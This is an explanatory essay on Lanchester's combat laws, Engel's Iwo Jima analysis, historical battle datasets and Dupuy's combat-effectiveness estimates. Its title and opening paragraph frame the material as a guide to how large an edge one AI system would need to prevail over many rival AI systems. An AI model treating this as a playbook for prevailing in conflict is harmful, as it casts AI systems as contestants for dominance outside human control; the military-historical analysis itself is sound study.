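# Quality against numbers in battle: how large an edge has let outnumbered forces win, and what that implies for rival AI systems

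## How a quality edge is weighed against numbers: Lanchester's laws

Small forces have sometimes beaten much larger ones. Historians usually credit better training, weapons or handling, and since the First World War military analysts have tried to calculate how many enemy soldiers, tanks or aircraft one of their own is worth. Planners want such numbers because they often have to choose between a few expensive units and many cheap ones. More recently, writers on advanced AI have returned to some of the same battles and conquests to learn how far ahead one AI system would have to be to prevail against many slightly weaker ones.

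If one side has twice as many units as the other, each unit on the smaller side must be twice as good for the fight to come out even in some kinds of fighting, and four times as good in others. The gap between these two requirements widens quickly as the larger side's numerical advantage grows.

The standard account of the difference comes from *Aircraft in Warfare* (Lanchester, 1916), which reprints a series of articles published in the journal *Engineering* between September and December 1914. Lanchester was a British engineer writing mainly about military flying, and he introduced his two chapters on the value of numbers as a digression. Osipov independently arrived at similar equations in *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties* (1915), a five-part series for a Russian military journal.

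### The square law

Lanchester started by contrasting old weapons with firearms. A swordsman parries blows with his sword or shield, and in an unbroken battle line one man ordinarily faces one man, so a general who brings twice as many men to part of the field does not get twice as many swords into use. A rifleman can defend himself against another only by shooting him first, and any number of riflemen within range can aim at the same target. The side with more men therefore puts each enemy under heavier fire than each of its own men receives.

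Call the sides Blue and Red, and let B and R be the number of units each still has at time t. Each Blue unit puts b Red units out of action per unit of time, and each Red unit puts r Blue units out of action. These two constants are the kill rates. If everyone on both sides is firing at a live target, Blue's losses depend on how many Reds are shooting, and Red's on how many Blues:

dB/dt = −rR

dR/dt = −bB

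Multiply the top equation by bB and the bottom one by rR. Both right-hand sides become −brBR, so

bB · dB/dt = rR · dR/dt

The left side is half the rate at which bB² changes, and the right side is half the rate at which rR² changes. The two quantities therefore fall by equal amounts throughout the fight, and the difference between them never moves:

bB² − rR² = constant

The sign of that constant determines who wins. If it is positive, B cannot reach zero, because that would leave only −rR², which cannot be positive, so Red must run out first. If it is negative, Blue runs out first. Lanchester called a force's kill rate times the square of its numbers its "fighting strength", and the side that starts with more of it wins.

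If 100 Blue units fight 200 Red ones, Red's fighting strength is 40,000r and Blue's is 10,000b, so Blue needs more than 4 times Red's kill rate to win. At exactly 4 times, the two sides shrink in a constant 1:2 ratio until both are wiped out. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (Panchev and Vitanov, 2008) gives the general rule that a force facing n times its own numbers needs more than n² times the enemy's effectiveness.

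If Blue's kill rate is 5 times Red's, the constant is 5 × 10,000 − 40,000 = 10,000 (taking r as 1). When the last Red is gone, 5B² must equal 10,000, so B is the square root of 2,000 and about 45 Blues survive. If Blue's kill rate is 3 times Red's, Blue loses and Red finishes with 100 of its 200 units. MacKay (2005) uses that last case to introduce the law in *Lanchester combat models*, and concedes that the result is rather counter-intuitive.

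Lanchester illustrated the square law with the example of a machine-gunner who does as much damage as sixteen riflemen. Replacing a battalion of 1,000 riflemen would take 250 such gunners, not the 63 or so that dividing by sixteen gives. Each gunner draws the fire that four riflemen would have shared, so he lasts a quarter as long and does the work of four riflemen over his lifetime in the battle. The same reasoning applies to the 100 Blues against the 200 Reds. To break even, each Blue has to take out two Reds, and he has half as long to do it because he faces twice as much fire.

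Counting ten-man sections instead of individual men does not change which side wins. MacKay finds that the change of unit rescales both fighting strengths by the same factor. This holds only if a section fights no better than ten separate men would. If grouping helps, the kill rates themselves have changed.

### The linear law

Two quite different kinds of fighting lead to a gentler rule.

One is the old battle line. If only p pairs of fighters can be in contact at any moment, losses depend on p and not on how many others are standing behind:

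dB/dt = −rp,  dR/dt = −bp

The other is fire at a place instead of at a person, such as shells dropped on a wood or volleys at a distant ridge. The chance that a shell hits somebody grows with the number of people in the wood, so each side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

dB/dt = −rRB,  dR/dt = −bBR

(Here b and r measure how quickly one shooter hits any given enemy within the area, so they are not quite the kill rates of the square law. "Effectiveness" is the safer word.) In both cases, dividing one equation by the other leaves dR/dB = b/r. Blue's losses and Red's losses stand in a fixed ratio from the first minute to the last, and the conserved quantity has no squares in it:

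bB − rR = constant

Under this law, the 100 Blues need more than 2 times the effectiveness of the 200 Reds to win. At 5 times, the constant is 500 − 200 = 300, so 5B = 300 when no Reds are left, and 60 Blues survive. In the duelling version, five Reds fall for every Blue, so Blue loses 40 fighters killing all 200 Reds.

According to Johnson and MacKay (2015), the linear law applies to a series of one-on-one duels and the square law to all-against-all fighting. They wrote their paper because people have also applied the laws to animals, including ants, lions and chimpanzees. Lanchester thought the purest case of all-against-all fighting would be combat between aircraft, which can attack a target from above and below as well as from every side. He thought land battles would obey the square law only roughly.

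Commanders can partly choose which law applies. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners facing 1,200 riflemen, with each gun again worth sixteen rifles. At long range, with both sides firing into an area, the riflemen lose sixteen men for every gunner and must eventually be beaten, since 16 × 100 is more than 1,200. But if the riflemen charge and lose half their number on the way in, the survivors fight at close range, where each man can be targeted individually and the square law applies. The 600 remaining riflemen then have a fighting strength of 360,000 against the gunners' 160,000. So the larger force should close the distance almost regardless of losses. MacKay draws the converse lesson that a small but good force should avoid a general mêlée and pick off opponents a few at a time.

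The two sides can also be under different laws. In an ambush, the hidden side can aim, while its victims can only fire into the area where they think the shots are coming from. Panchev and Vitanov model this with a mixed pair of equations, in which the conserved quantity squares the victims' numbers but not the ambushers'. Their formula implies that for 100 ambushers to beat 200 victims, each ambusher must kill at a little over 2 times the rate at which each victim can kill at the start of the fight. In an open battle where both sides aim, they would need 4 times the rate. Firing blind also lowers the victims' kill rate, which makes the required ratio easier to reach.

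MacKay considers a related case, a very small force with far better weapons. Each of its members always has someone to shoot at, while most of the enemy cannot find a target, so the enemy's extra numbers give it little advantage. In his model, the small force wins at least the early part of the battle if it would have won comfortably under the linear law, even though everyone uses aimed fire. It may still lose later, once the field has thinned out and the square law applies again.

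### Dividing the enemy

Suppose the 200 arrive as two groups of 100, and Blue can finish the first before the second arrives. Under the square law, each group takes 100² × r = 10,000r off Blue's fighting strength, so the two groups take 20,000r in total, compared with 40,000r if all 200 fought together. Blue now needs only twice their kill rate.

In general, suppose a force faces N times its own numbers, arriving in m equal groups one after another. Each group has N/m times the force's numbers, so its fighting strength is proportional to (N/m)². The strengths of the m groups add up to N²/m, and the smaller force's kill-rate edge must exceed that total for it to win. Against ten times its numbers, it needs an edge of 100 if they all come at once, 50 if they come in two groups, and 10 if they come in ten. When each group is the same size as the smaller force, m equals N and the required edge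 is N, the same as under the linear law. With even smaller groups, the required edge falls below N.

MacKay gets the same result, that dividing a force into N equal parts cuts its fighting strength N-fold, and applies it to the fight that Blue lost above, 100 against 200 with 3 times the kill rate. If Blue fights the 200 in two halves, one after the other, it wins with about 58 of its 100 units left. Lanchester's example assumes troops of equal quality. An army of 50,000 can fight armies of 40,000 and 30,000 in turn on even terms, because 50² = 40² + 30². If the two smaller armies join up first, their fighting strength is nearly double that of the 50,000.

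Lanchester also considered the extreme case, in which reinforcements arrive in very small detachments. Their total fighting value then tends to zero, however many there are, because each detachment is destroyed before it can do significant damage. He concluded that this is true of small parties caught in the open by a very large force, though at first it seemed to him to reduce the law to absurdity.

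Under the linear law, concentration has no value in itself. Each enemy group subtracts its own share from bB, and the shares sum to the same total whether the enemy comes in one mass or in twenty pieces.

The whole benefit depends on the groups coming one after another, and a divided enemy can be harder to beat than a single army if its parts attack together. Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi (2021), in *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare*, study one army attacked by several allied armies simultaneously, using the area-fire equations and assuming that the lone army splits its fire evenly among its attackers. The lone army then wins only if its effectiveness times its numbers exceeds the sum of the same product for each allied army, multiplied by the number of allied armies. An army of 100 facing two separate armies of 100 must therefore be more than 4 times as effective as its opponents,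 compared with more than twice as effective against a single army of 200.

Lanchester's main example was the plan Nelson wrote before Trafalgar. In a memorandum of 9 October 1805, Nelson assumed he would have 40 ships of the line against a combined French and Spanish fleet of 46. Two columns of 16 ships each would break into the enemy line at about its centre and further back, and overwhelm the 23 ships of the rear half. A separate column of 8 would keep the leading 23 from turning back to help.

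If all ships are equal, the square law implies that the 32 British ships destroy the 23 they attack and have the equivalent of about 22.2 left (√(32² − 23²) = √495). The other 8 are lost, but they reduce the leading half of the enemy fleet to about 21.6 (√(23² − 8²) = √465). In the second round 22.2 meet 21.6, and the British end with the equivalent of about five and a half ships. Lanchester noticed that splitting the enemy exactly in half works best under the law, because it minimizes the sum of the two squares. He also noticed that 32 is close to 23 × √2, or about 32.5, the force that could fight both halves one after the other on equal terms. He suspected that Nelson had some equivalent rule.

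If all 46 ships of the combined fleet had instead fired on the 40 British ships, the combined fleet would have won with about 23 ships left. Lanchester's original article presented this as the result of old-fashioned tactics, but he corrected it in a chapter he added for the book. Fleets of that period lined up ship against ship, so 34 pairs would have fought evenly while the remaining 6 British ships faced 12, leaving the combined fleet with a surplus of 10.4 ships. Nelson's plan still comes out ahead, but the conventional tactics would have left the enemy with less than half the surplus given in the original article.

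This analysis of a plan does not test the law. In the battle itself, 27 British ships faced 33, and the British attacked in two columns instead of three. Lanchester thought the light wind alone would have kept the enemy's leading ships out of the action. He also thought it extremely doubtful that better British seamanship and gunnery could have averted defeat in an old-style battle, but his equations don't settle that. With every ship in range of every other, a kill rate per ship 1.32 times the enemy's would have balanced 40 ships against 46, and 1.49 times would have balanced 27 against 33. These are not large edges, and he gives no figure for how much better the British gunners were.

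### Three numbers for one fight

Writers on quality in war often say that one force was "three times as good" as another without saying what they are measuring. The phrase has at least three meanings, and they are not interchangeable.

The multiplier may apply to the kill rate, as in everything above. It may instead apply to combat power, a score that analysts build by scaling a force's numbers up or down, so a multiplier of 2 means that 100 troops on one side count as 200 on the other. The combat effectiveness values that the American military historian T. N. Dupuy estimated for Second World War divisions are of this kind. Or the figure may be a loss exchange ratio, enemy losses divided by own losses, which is the easiest of the three to get from the historical record.

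Here is what each comes to when 100 Blues beat 200 Reds with 5 times the effectiveness.

| | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Blue's kill rate or effectiveness, relative to Red's | 5 | 5 |
| Reds that one Blue unit can balance (combat power) | 2.2 | 5 |
| Loss exchange ratio as the fight opens | 2.5 | 5 |
| Loss exchange ratio over the whole fight | 3.6 | 5 |
| Blue survivors | 45 | 60 |

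All of these meanings give 5 under the linear law, but they give different figures under the square law. The combat-power figure is then the square root of the kill-rate figure, because 100 Blues with 5 times the kill rate would balance 224 Reds. The loss exchange ratio starts low, while Red still has its numbers, and climbs as Red's fire weakens.

Blue could have beaten a force up to 2.24 times its own size, so a historian who inferred a limit of 3.6 times from its loss exchange ratio of 3.6 to 1 would be badly wrong. That ratio depends on the odds as well as the troops, whereas a kill rate is supposed to depend on the troops alone. Against only 100 Reds, the same Blues with the same weapons win and lose about 11, a ratio of more than 9 to 1.

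In an exactly balanced fight to the finish, both sides run out together, so the loss exchange ratio over the whole fight must equal the force ratio. Under either law, a force must therefore kill two for one to hold off double its numbers. To do that, it needs 4 times the enemy's kill rate under the square law, or 2 times the enemy's effectiveness under the linear law.

A common mistake is to apply a multiplier to the numbers and then square the result, which squares the multiplier too. The main point of the model is to keep the two separate. MacKay reports that some military teaching makes this mistake by counting 1,000 soldiers and 20 tanks, with each tank scored at 30, as 1,600 units and putting 1,600 into the square law. In the running example, 100 Blues with 5 times the kill rate would be entered as 500 units and appear to finish with about 92 per cent of their strength intact, when the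 correct figure is 45 per cent. The same mistake would make an edge of just over 2 seem enough against double numbers.

MacKay shows that, under Lanchester's equations, the strength of a fleet of unequal ships is their average effectiveness times the square of their total number. Lanchester himself had mistakenly proposed adding up the square roots of the ships' individual strengths and squaring the sum. Dupuy later tried to bring the two traditions together by modifying the aimed-fire equations to take in results from his own model of battles. In *A Note on Dupuy's QJM and New Square Law*, Geldenhuys and Botha conclude that the modified equations are not valid as a mathematical model of attrition.

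### What the laws take for granted

Attempts to fit either law to real battles have only partly succeeded. The square law's assumptions are few and fairly stark, so one can see in advance where it is likely to be wrong.

Every unit has to be able to reach a target from the start. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay list this among the assumptions that do not hold in reality, and Lanchester himself exempted small forces that are concealed or dug in. Suppose the ground lets only 100 of the 200 Reds fire at any one time, with the others replacing those who fall, while all the Blues can fire throughout. The edge that Blue needs then drops from 4 to 3. The obstacle can also be technical. Gunners on a battleship corrected their aim by watching their own shells fall, and when two ships fired at the same target, neither could be sure which splashes were its own. A senior naval officer told Lanchester that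 for this reason, if he had two ships against two, he would open the fight with only one of them. Lanchester replied that gunnery would have to adapt, because the advantage of concentration was overwhelming. His equations do imply that advantage, but they don't show that the gunners could adapt.

Fire must also shift instantly from a dead target to a live one. Atkinson and colleagues point out that armies have long had trouble telling whether a target is already out of action, and waste effort as a result. This probably hurts the larger side more, since it has more shooters for each target, but that depends largely on how it divides the targets among them.

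The equations leave out retreat and assume that both sides fight until one is wiped out. (Cangiotti and colleagues note that if the calculation continues past that point, the square-law equations give the beaten army negative numbers and make the winner grow without limit.) Real forces give up long before the last man, and the point at which they do can matter as much as the kill rate. If, in the example of 100 units against 200, the larger side breaks off after losing a fifth of its units and the smaller side only after losing half, the smaller side needs an edge of about 1.9 to win, compared with more than 4 in a fight to the finish. If the tolerances are reversed, even a very large edge may not be enough.

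Finally, b and r are constants, so the model leaves out fatigue, cover, learning and ammunition running out. Lanchester reckoned that an aeroplane with four times the rate of fire is worth two ordinary machines, but only while its ammunition lasts. For that reason, he doubted whether a one-pounder gun with about 100 rounds was worth mounting. The constants are also averages, so they mean little when only a few units are left on either side.

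Lanchester was stricter than many of his successors about what the equations could include. He thought it reasonable to assign a number to a weapon's accuracy or rate of fire, but he left out training and morale. He wrote that they could no more enter an equation than one could judge the quality of wine by weighing it.

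## Iwo Jima and later tests of the square law

The best-known evidence for the square law is J. H. Engel's 1954 analysis of the battle for Iwo Jima, a Pacific island where about 21,500 Japanese troops fought an American landing in February and March 1945. The Americans began with 54,000 men and added 6,000 on the third day and 13,000 on the sixth. Marine Corps historians had compiled daily totals of killed, wounded and missing, so Engel could work out how many Americans were still in action each day. For the Japanese he had only two figures, the size of the garrison at the start and approximately zero at the end.

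### Engel's fit

Engel first estimated how quickly each American put Japanese soldiers out of action. American strength, added up over 36 days, comes to about 2 million soldier-days. Dividing the 21,500 Japanese losses by that total gives a kill rate of 0.0106 per American per day. With this rate and the square law, he could calculate how many Japanese should have been left each day. He then divided American losses by the sum of those calculated Japanese strengths, which gave 0.0544 Americans per Japanese soldier per day. (For this step he used only the first 29 days, because the Americans then declared the island secure and he thought the fighting afterwards was of a different kind.)

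Engel judged by eye that the calculated American strengths fit the real ones well. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, repeated the work with the same data and got an R² of 0.994, where 1 would be a perfect fit. In the daily figures Stymfal prints, Engel's calculated strength is never off by more than about 800 men, out of 50,000 to 66,000.

The ratio of the two kill rates is about 5 in favour of the Japanese, which was not enough to win. Under the square law, 21,500 men need a ratio of 6.3 to hold off 54,000, and 11.5 to hold off all 73,000 at once. The Japanese fought from caves and concrete positions, with mortars already aimed at the landing beaches, so an unknown share of their advantage came from their defences rather than from the soldiers themselves.

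The close fit is limited evidence for the law, because Engel chose both kill rates to make total losses come out about right, and almost any law with two free parameters can be fitted that way. Only the shape of the American curve between the first and last days tests the law. Johnson (1989), in *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice*, repeats the criticism that Engel tested the model on the same data he had used to estimate it.

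The R² is also less impressive than it looks, because much of the variation in American strength comes from the two reinforcements, which are inputs to every model. A model in which the Americans lose 580 men every day, whatever the Japanese do, contains no theory of combat but still scores about 0.91 on Stymfal's measure.

### Putting other exponents into the equations

To compare the square law with its rivals, Stymfal used a more general pair of equations from Bracken's *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign* (1995):

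dB/dt = −r · R^p · B^q

dR/dt = −b · B^p · R^q

Here p sets how strongly a side's losses depend on the enemy's numbers, and q how strongly they depend on its own. The square law has p = 1 and q = 0, and the linear law has p = 1 and q = 1. The logarithmic law has p = 0 and q = 1, so each side loses men in proportion to its own numbers, however many enemies it faces, as might happen if disease caused most of the deaths.

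Dividing one equation by the other and integrating, as in the derivation of the square law, shows that the two sides are evenly matched when

b · B^n = r · R^n, where n = p − q + 1

The exponent on numbers, n, is 2 for the square law, 1 for the linear law and 0 for the logarithmic law. A force facing N times its own numbers needs a quality edge of N^n.

Stymfal tested more than 10,000 combinations of p and q against the Iwo Jima data. The best was p = 1.05 and q = 0, very close to the square law, but a wide range of other combinations also scored above 0.99. The linear law scored 0.90 and the logarithmic law 0.94. Stymfal's explanation is that the Japanese curve has to be right only on the first and last days, so its shape in between can vary to fit the American figures.

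The estimated quality multiplier depends heavily on the choice of law. Under the square law, the Japanese had about 5 times the American kill rate. Under Stymfal's best linear fit, the two sides were equally effective, since each lost about 21,000 men. The linear fit is clearly poorer, but the factor of 5 assumes the square law.

### The Ardennes and Kursk

Daily figures for both sides allow a stricter test of the square law. Bracken had them for the Ardennes, where Germany attacked the Allies in December 1944. He combined troops, tanks, armoured carriers and artillery into one weighted strength for each side and looked for the exponents that best fitted the first ten days. Yigit (2000), in *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes*, reports that the linear law fitted best in all four of Bracken's versions. Bracken also found that Allied soldiers were individually more effective than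 German ones when he counted only combat forces, but that the difference vanished when he added support troops, which suggests that a quality multiplier can depend on which troops the analyst counts.

Fricker (1998) reanalyzed the Ardennes using data from the whole campaign instead of ten days, added air sorties, and used regression on logarithms. Neither the linear nor the square law fitted well. According to Stymfal, his best fit had p = 0 and q = 3. Taken literally, this means that doubling an army multiplies its own daily losses by eight and has no effect on the enemy's, which is implausible.

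Studies of Kursk, the German offensive on the Eastern Front in July 1943, disagree in the same way. Clemens found that the logarithmic law did better than the other two. Lucas and Dinges (2004) preferred the linear law and recommended counting only combat units and dividing the battle into phases. Lucas and Turkes (2004) fitted both Kursk and the Ardennes and concluded that none of the three laws fitted well or consistently beat the others.

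| Battle and analyst | Best fit | Exponent on numbers (n) | Edge needed when outnumbered 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima, Stymfal | p = 1.05, q = 0 | 2.05 | 9.5 |
| Ardennes, Bracken | linear law | 1 | 3 |
| Ardennes, Fricker | p = 0, q = 3 | −2 | 0.11 |
| Kursk, Clemens | logarithmic law | 0 | 1 |
| Kursk, Lucas and Dinges | linear law | 1 | 3 |

Later work has mostly made the models more flexible. Das, in *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations*, gives tanks and artillery at Kursk separate kill rates and exponents, and improves the fit by splitting the operation into stages. But extra parameters nearly always improve a fit, so the improvement is not much evidence for the underlying law. Das also notes that a Bayesian analysis of the Ardennes by Wiper, Pettit and Young gave substantially different estimates from the usual least-squares method.

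One likely reason for the disagreement is that a large army's strength changes little in a few weeks, especially if reinforcements replace its losses. The daily figures then contain little information about what would have happened to an army half the size. Hartley and Helmbold (1995) found a similar problem in the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War. The square law with constant kill rates failed, and the data fitted better when they treated the campaign as three separate battles. But a model in which losses stayed constant within each battle fitted just as well.

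### Hundreds of battles

Force ratios vary much more between battles than within one, so some analysts have compared many battles instead. Under the general equations, Blue's losses divided by Red's should be proportional to (R/B)^(n − 1) when losses are small. If the square law holds, an army with twice the enemy's numbers and equal quality should suffer half the enemy's losses. Under the linear law, both armies should suffer equal losses.

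Larger armies have often gained less from their numbers than either law predicts. In *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, Fain (1977) studied 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944 and found a slope of −0.594 between the logarithms of the loss ratio and the force ratio. That slope implies an n of about 0.4, which means the larger side tended to lose more men. Willard had earlier found slopes between −0.27 and −0.87 for battles from 1618 to 1905, or an n between about 0.1 and 0.7. But Fain's points were so scattered that she thought a line sloping the other way would have fit almost as well.

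These figures probably understate the value of numbers, because commanders tend to bring more men when the task is harder, as when attacking a fortified ridge. When Fain replaced headcounts with estimates of combat power that allowed for weapons, posture, terrain and sometimes morale, the slope became +0.466, which corresponds to an n of about 1.5. However, some of those allowances were judgements that analysts made after the battles.

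Helmbold and Khan (1986) asked the simpler question of whether the larger force wins. Their study for the US Army, *Combat History Analysis Study Effort (CHASE)*, used a database of 601 land battles fought between 1600 and 1973, three of which lacked the strength figures they needed.

| Attackers per defender | Battles | Attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/3 | 5 | 60% |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 45 | 47% |
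| 2/3 to 3/2 | 246 | 58% |
| 3/2 to 3 | 196 | 63% |
| More than 3 | 106 | 74% |

Numbers helped, but much less than the square law predicts for sides of similar quality that fight to the end. Attackers who faced between 1.5 and 3 times their own numbers still won almost half the time. Under the square law, they would have needed between 2.25 and 9 times the enemy's kill rate. Some may have had it, but others presumably attacked because they knew they had another advantage, such as a badly placed or unprepared enemy. Outnumbered commanders without such an advantage tended not to attack.

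Most of these battles also stopped long before either side ran out of men. The median attacker lost about 7 per cent of his force and the median defender about 12 per cent. Iwo Jima, where one side fought almost to the last man, is very unusual. Helmbold and Khan also tested a rule like those war games use to decide when a force gives up, based on the share of men it has lost, and the data contradicted it.

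They concluded that force ratio is an inadequate predictor of victory. Two other measures did much better, including the attacker's percentage losses divided by the defender's. But nobody knows the losses until the battle is over, so these measures are of little use to a planner trying to predict the outcome.

The same table is relevant to the military rule of thumb that an attacker needs a 3 to 1 advantage at the point of attack. Attackers with that advantage won 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent for attackers overall, so the advantage is neither necessary nor sufficient for victory. However, the table gives the ratio for each whole battle, and the attacker may have had a much higher ratio at the decisive point. Liang and Zhong (2025), in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, add chance to the square law and find that whether the rule holds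 depends mainly on the two sides' relative effectiveness and their tolerance for losses.

Later studies with more battles had similar results. Yigit used the Army's CDB90 data set, which covers 660 battles from 1600 to 1982, and grouped 552 of them into 17 campaigns. The attacker's chance of winning generally rose with the force ratio, but the ratio did not reliably predict individual outcomes. In *Butcher's Bills*, Hickman (2023) used two sets of 945 and 823 engagements from the French wars of 1792 to 1815, including raids and skirmishes as well as major battles. Superior numbers were associated with victory, but also with higher casualties.

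Errors in the battle records affect all such results. While preparing the 601 battles for a computer, Helmbold and Khan logged more than 400 omissions, contradictions, ambiguities and misprints. One entry described an Egyptian force as withdrawing with heavy losses when it had lost 2.1 per cent of its men. Another listed Russia's Brusilov offensive of 1916 as both a win for the attacker and a stalemate. In one battle of 1644, the recorded losses differ by a factor of 3,000. Helmbold and Khan's measures also predicted the winner much less well for many battles from the Second World War onwards, and they thought bad data was the most likely explanation. Yigit calls the quality of CDB90 good, but it too has many gaps.

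### Numbers present and numbers engaged

An army's total headcount includes men who never get near the enemy. Kirkpatrick (2021), in *How Important are Superior Numbers?*, tried to exclude them from his analysis of the American Civil War. He found that the ratio of losses was inversely proportional to the ratio of numbers "effectively engaged", so a side with twice as many men in action lost about half as many as its opponent. He concludes that getting units into action matters more than having them, and that analysts should stop applying the square law indiscriminately.

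His conclusion is sensible, but the relation he found is the one the square law predicts. Dividing Lanchester's two aimed-fire equations gives

Blue's losses / Red's losses = (r/b) × (R/B)

Under the square law with equal kill rates, 200 men fighting 100 should lose one man for every two they put out of action. Under the linear law they would lose one for one, and under the logarithmic law two for every one. The square-law ratio is exact only from moment to moment, but it is a good approximation when both sides lose a small share of their men. Kirkpatrick's finding therefore supports the square law for troops who are fighting each other, but shows that it can be badly wrong when applied to everyone on the field.

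One possible weakness is that somebody has to decide which troops were effectively engaged. If that decision rests partly on how much damage a unit did, the method itself produces some of the relation.

The distinction may also explain an older and apparently contrary result from the same war. Johnson describes a study by Weiss (1966) in which the larger side tended to suffer relatively lower losses in small battles, as the square law predicts. In battles with more than 15,000 troops on both sides, each side instead tended to lose men in proportion to the number it had committed. Weiss suggested that a growing force becomes an easier target while its firepower levels off. Artillery can hit men waiting behind a crowded front who are unable to shoot back.

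Crowding may have affected Iwo Jima too. One entry that Helmbold and Khan questioned lists 32,000 Americans attacking 2,685 Japanese in the final phase, on a front 1.8 kilometres wide. Helmbold and Khan doubted that all the attackers, almost 18 per metre of front, could fight. Counting them all as engaged would make each American look less effective than he was, and so inflate the Japanese edge of 5.

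Even when troops can see and reach each other, they do not always fight as the square law assumes. Johnson studied mock battles at the US Army's National Training Center, a desert site where training devices show clearly when somebody has scored a kill. He expected conditions there to suit the law, but an exponential law, in which each side's losses depend on its own numbers, seemed more appropriate. He attributed this to poor fire control and to suppression, in which fire keeps soldiers' heads down without hitting them.

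### What a force outnumbered 3 to 1 needs

A reasonable working range for n is 1 to 2. The upper end suits forces that can all fire aimed shots at the enemy. Kirkpatrick's count of engaged troops is the best evidence for it, and Iwo Jima is weaker evidence. The lower end suits large armies fighting over days or weeks, where the linear law has fit the data best about as often as any other law. Some estimates fall below 1, but they come from headcounts that mix easy attacks with hard ones, or from fits that change with the method, so they are a poor basis for assuming that extra troops are worthless.

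A force outnumbered 3 to 1 needs 9 times the enemy's kill rate at the upper end and 3 times its effectiveness at the lower end. If n were 1.5, it would need an edge of 5.2 times.

Much of the difference depends on how many of the larger force can fight at once. If 100 Blues face 300 Reds but the ground again lets only 100 Reds fire at a time, Blue needs an edge of 5 instead of 9. A historian who knows only that one side had three times as many men in the theatre cannot tell which figure applies, because the ratio where the forces met may have been quite different.

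## German and Allied divisions, 1943 to 1945: Dupuy's estimates

Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel, worked out what each side's numbers, weapons and position should have achieved in a battle, compared that with what happened, and attributed the difference to the quality of the troops. His best-known result is that German divisions in the Second World War were about 20 to 30 per cent better than the American and British divisions they fought. Over the next two decades, US Army officers wrote four books arguing otherwise.

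### The Quantified Judgment Model

Dupuy called his method the Quantified Judgment Model (QJM). The analyst gives every weapon a lethality score and combines the scores with the number of troops and their mobility into one figure for force strength. The analyst then multiplies that figure by factors for terrain, weather, surprise, fortifications, and whether the force is attacking, defending or delaying. Dividing one side's total by the other's gives a prediction of how the battle should go if the troops are equally good. Finally, the analyst scores how the battle actually went, using the casualties each side inflicted, the ground it gained or held, and how far it accomplished its mission.

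Hartley, Posen and colleagues (1991), in *Forecasting Relative Combat Effectiveness*, write the model as a ratio of combat power, P:

P₁ / P₂ = (S₁ × F₁ × Q₁) / (S₂ × F₂ × Q₂)

S is force strength, F covers the circumstances, and Q is the quality of the troops. Nobody has an objective way to measure Q for one army alone. But if the ratio of the two sides' actual results stands in for P₁/P₂, then Q₁/Q₂ is the only unknown left. That ratio is the combat effectiveness value:

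CEV = (ratio of actual results) ÷ (S₁F₁ / S₂F₂)

Geldenhuys and Botha give a full set of numbers for one battle, though from an earlier war. At Talana in 1899, the first major battle of the Boer War, British troops drove a Boer force off two hills. Wagner and Erasmus put the battle through the QJM:

| | British | Boers | British ÷ Boers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force strength (S) | 26,916 | 8,056 | 3.34 |
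| Circumstances (F) | 0.90 | 1.58 | 0.57 |
| Predicted combat power (S × F) | 24,271 | 12,691 | 1.91 |
| Score for the actual result | 7.16 | 3.00 | 2.39 |

The British did better than predicted, and dividing 2.39 by 1.91 gives them a CEV of 1.25. Wagner and Erasmus took this as a sign that the British were better organized, trained and commanded.

However, the British also lost more than twice as many men as the Boers. The British still score higher because they took the hills, and the scores for mission and ground outweighed the casualties. The result is just as sensitive to the value assigned to the hills. Wagner and Erasmus's factors made the circumstances 1.75 times as favourable to the Boers as to the British. At 1.40, the British CEV would have been 1, meaning they had no edge in quality.

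Geldenhuys and Botha also found that Dupuy's definition is circular, because it includes the CEV in the predicted combat power and then uses that prediction to calculate the CEV. Taken literally, his equations give the cube root of the figure above, which lowers the British edge at Talana from 1.25 to 1.08. Geldenhuys and Botha recommend leaving the CEV out of the prediction, as the table does.

Doubling a force of the same make-up doubles S, so combat power in the QJM is linear in numbers. A CEV of 1.2 therefore offsets odds of only 1.2 to 1, and a force outnumbered 3 to 1 in otherwise equal circumstances needs a CEV of 3 to match its opponent. Defending could easily matter more than a CEV of 1.2, since Dupuy valued a defender's posture at 1.2 to 1.6. With a posture factor of 1.5 and a CEV of 1.2, a defender could hold off odds of 1.8 to 1, mostly because of posture.

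### The estimates

Dupuy based his figure for the Western Allies largely on engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944, and his original range was 1.2 to 1.3. Hartley and colleagues later ran the QJM on 56 engagements from both world wars. The table gives the average German CEV against each opponent, the number of engagements and, for most pairings, the lowest and highest values.

| Germans against | First World War | Second World War |
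|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.49 (10 engagements, 0.25 to 0.97) | 1.23 (10 engagements, 0.68 to 2.18) |
| Britain | 1.22 (9 engagements, 0.60 to 2.41) | 1.54 (9 engagements) |
| Russia or Soviet Union | 3.15 (9 engagements, 1.56 to 5.49) | 2.85 (9 engagements, 1.56 to 4.35) |

The values vary widely between engagements, and the Americans scored higher than the Germans in four of their ten Second World War engagements. The average German edge of 1.23 therefore has a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so these ten engagements alone cannot rule out equal quality. The average also depends on which side's effectiveness is in the numerator. Averaging the ratios of American to German effectiveness and then inverting the result reduces the German edge to 1.11. (A simple average favours the side in the numerator, because ratios have no upper limit but cannot fall below 0.) The Soviet figure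 is much more secure, since the Germans came out at least 1.5 times as effective in all nine engagements.

In 1918 the Americans were about twice as effective as the Germans by this measure. Hartley and colleagues suggest that the German troops were dispirited after their last great offensive failed, while the Americans were fresh and eager. This seems plausible, and it implies that a CEV describes two armies at a particular time rather than a lasting national quality. Comparing armies through a common opponent is even riskier. Dividing the German figure against Russia by the one against the United States gives the Americans a First World War CEV of 6.4 over the Russians, which is above the maximum of 6 that the QJM's own rules generally allow. Christopher Lawrence, a military analyst who worked for Dupuy and now directs the Dupuy Institute, warns in the institute's *Response 2 (Performance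 of Armies)* (2018) that the method can only compare armies that have fought each other.

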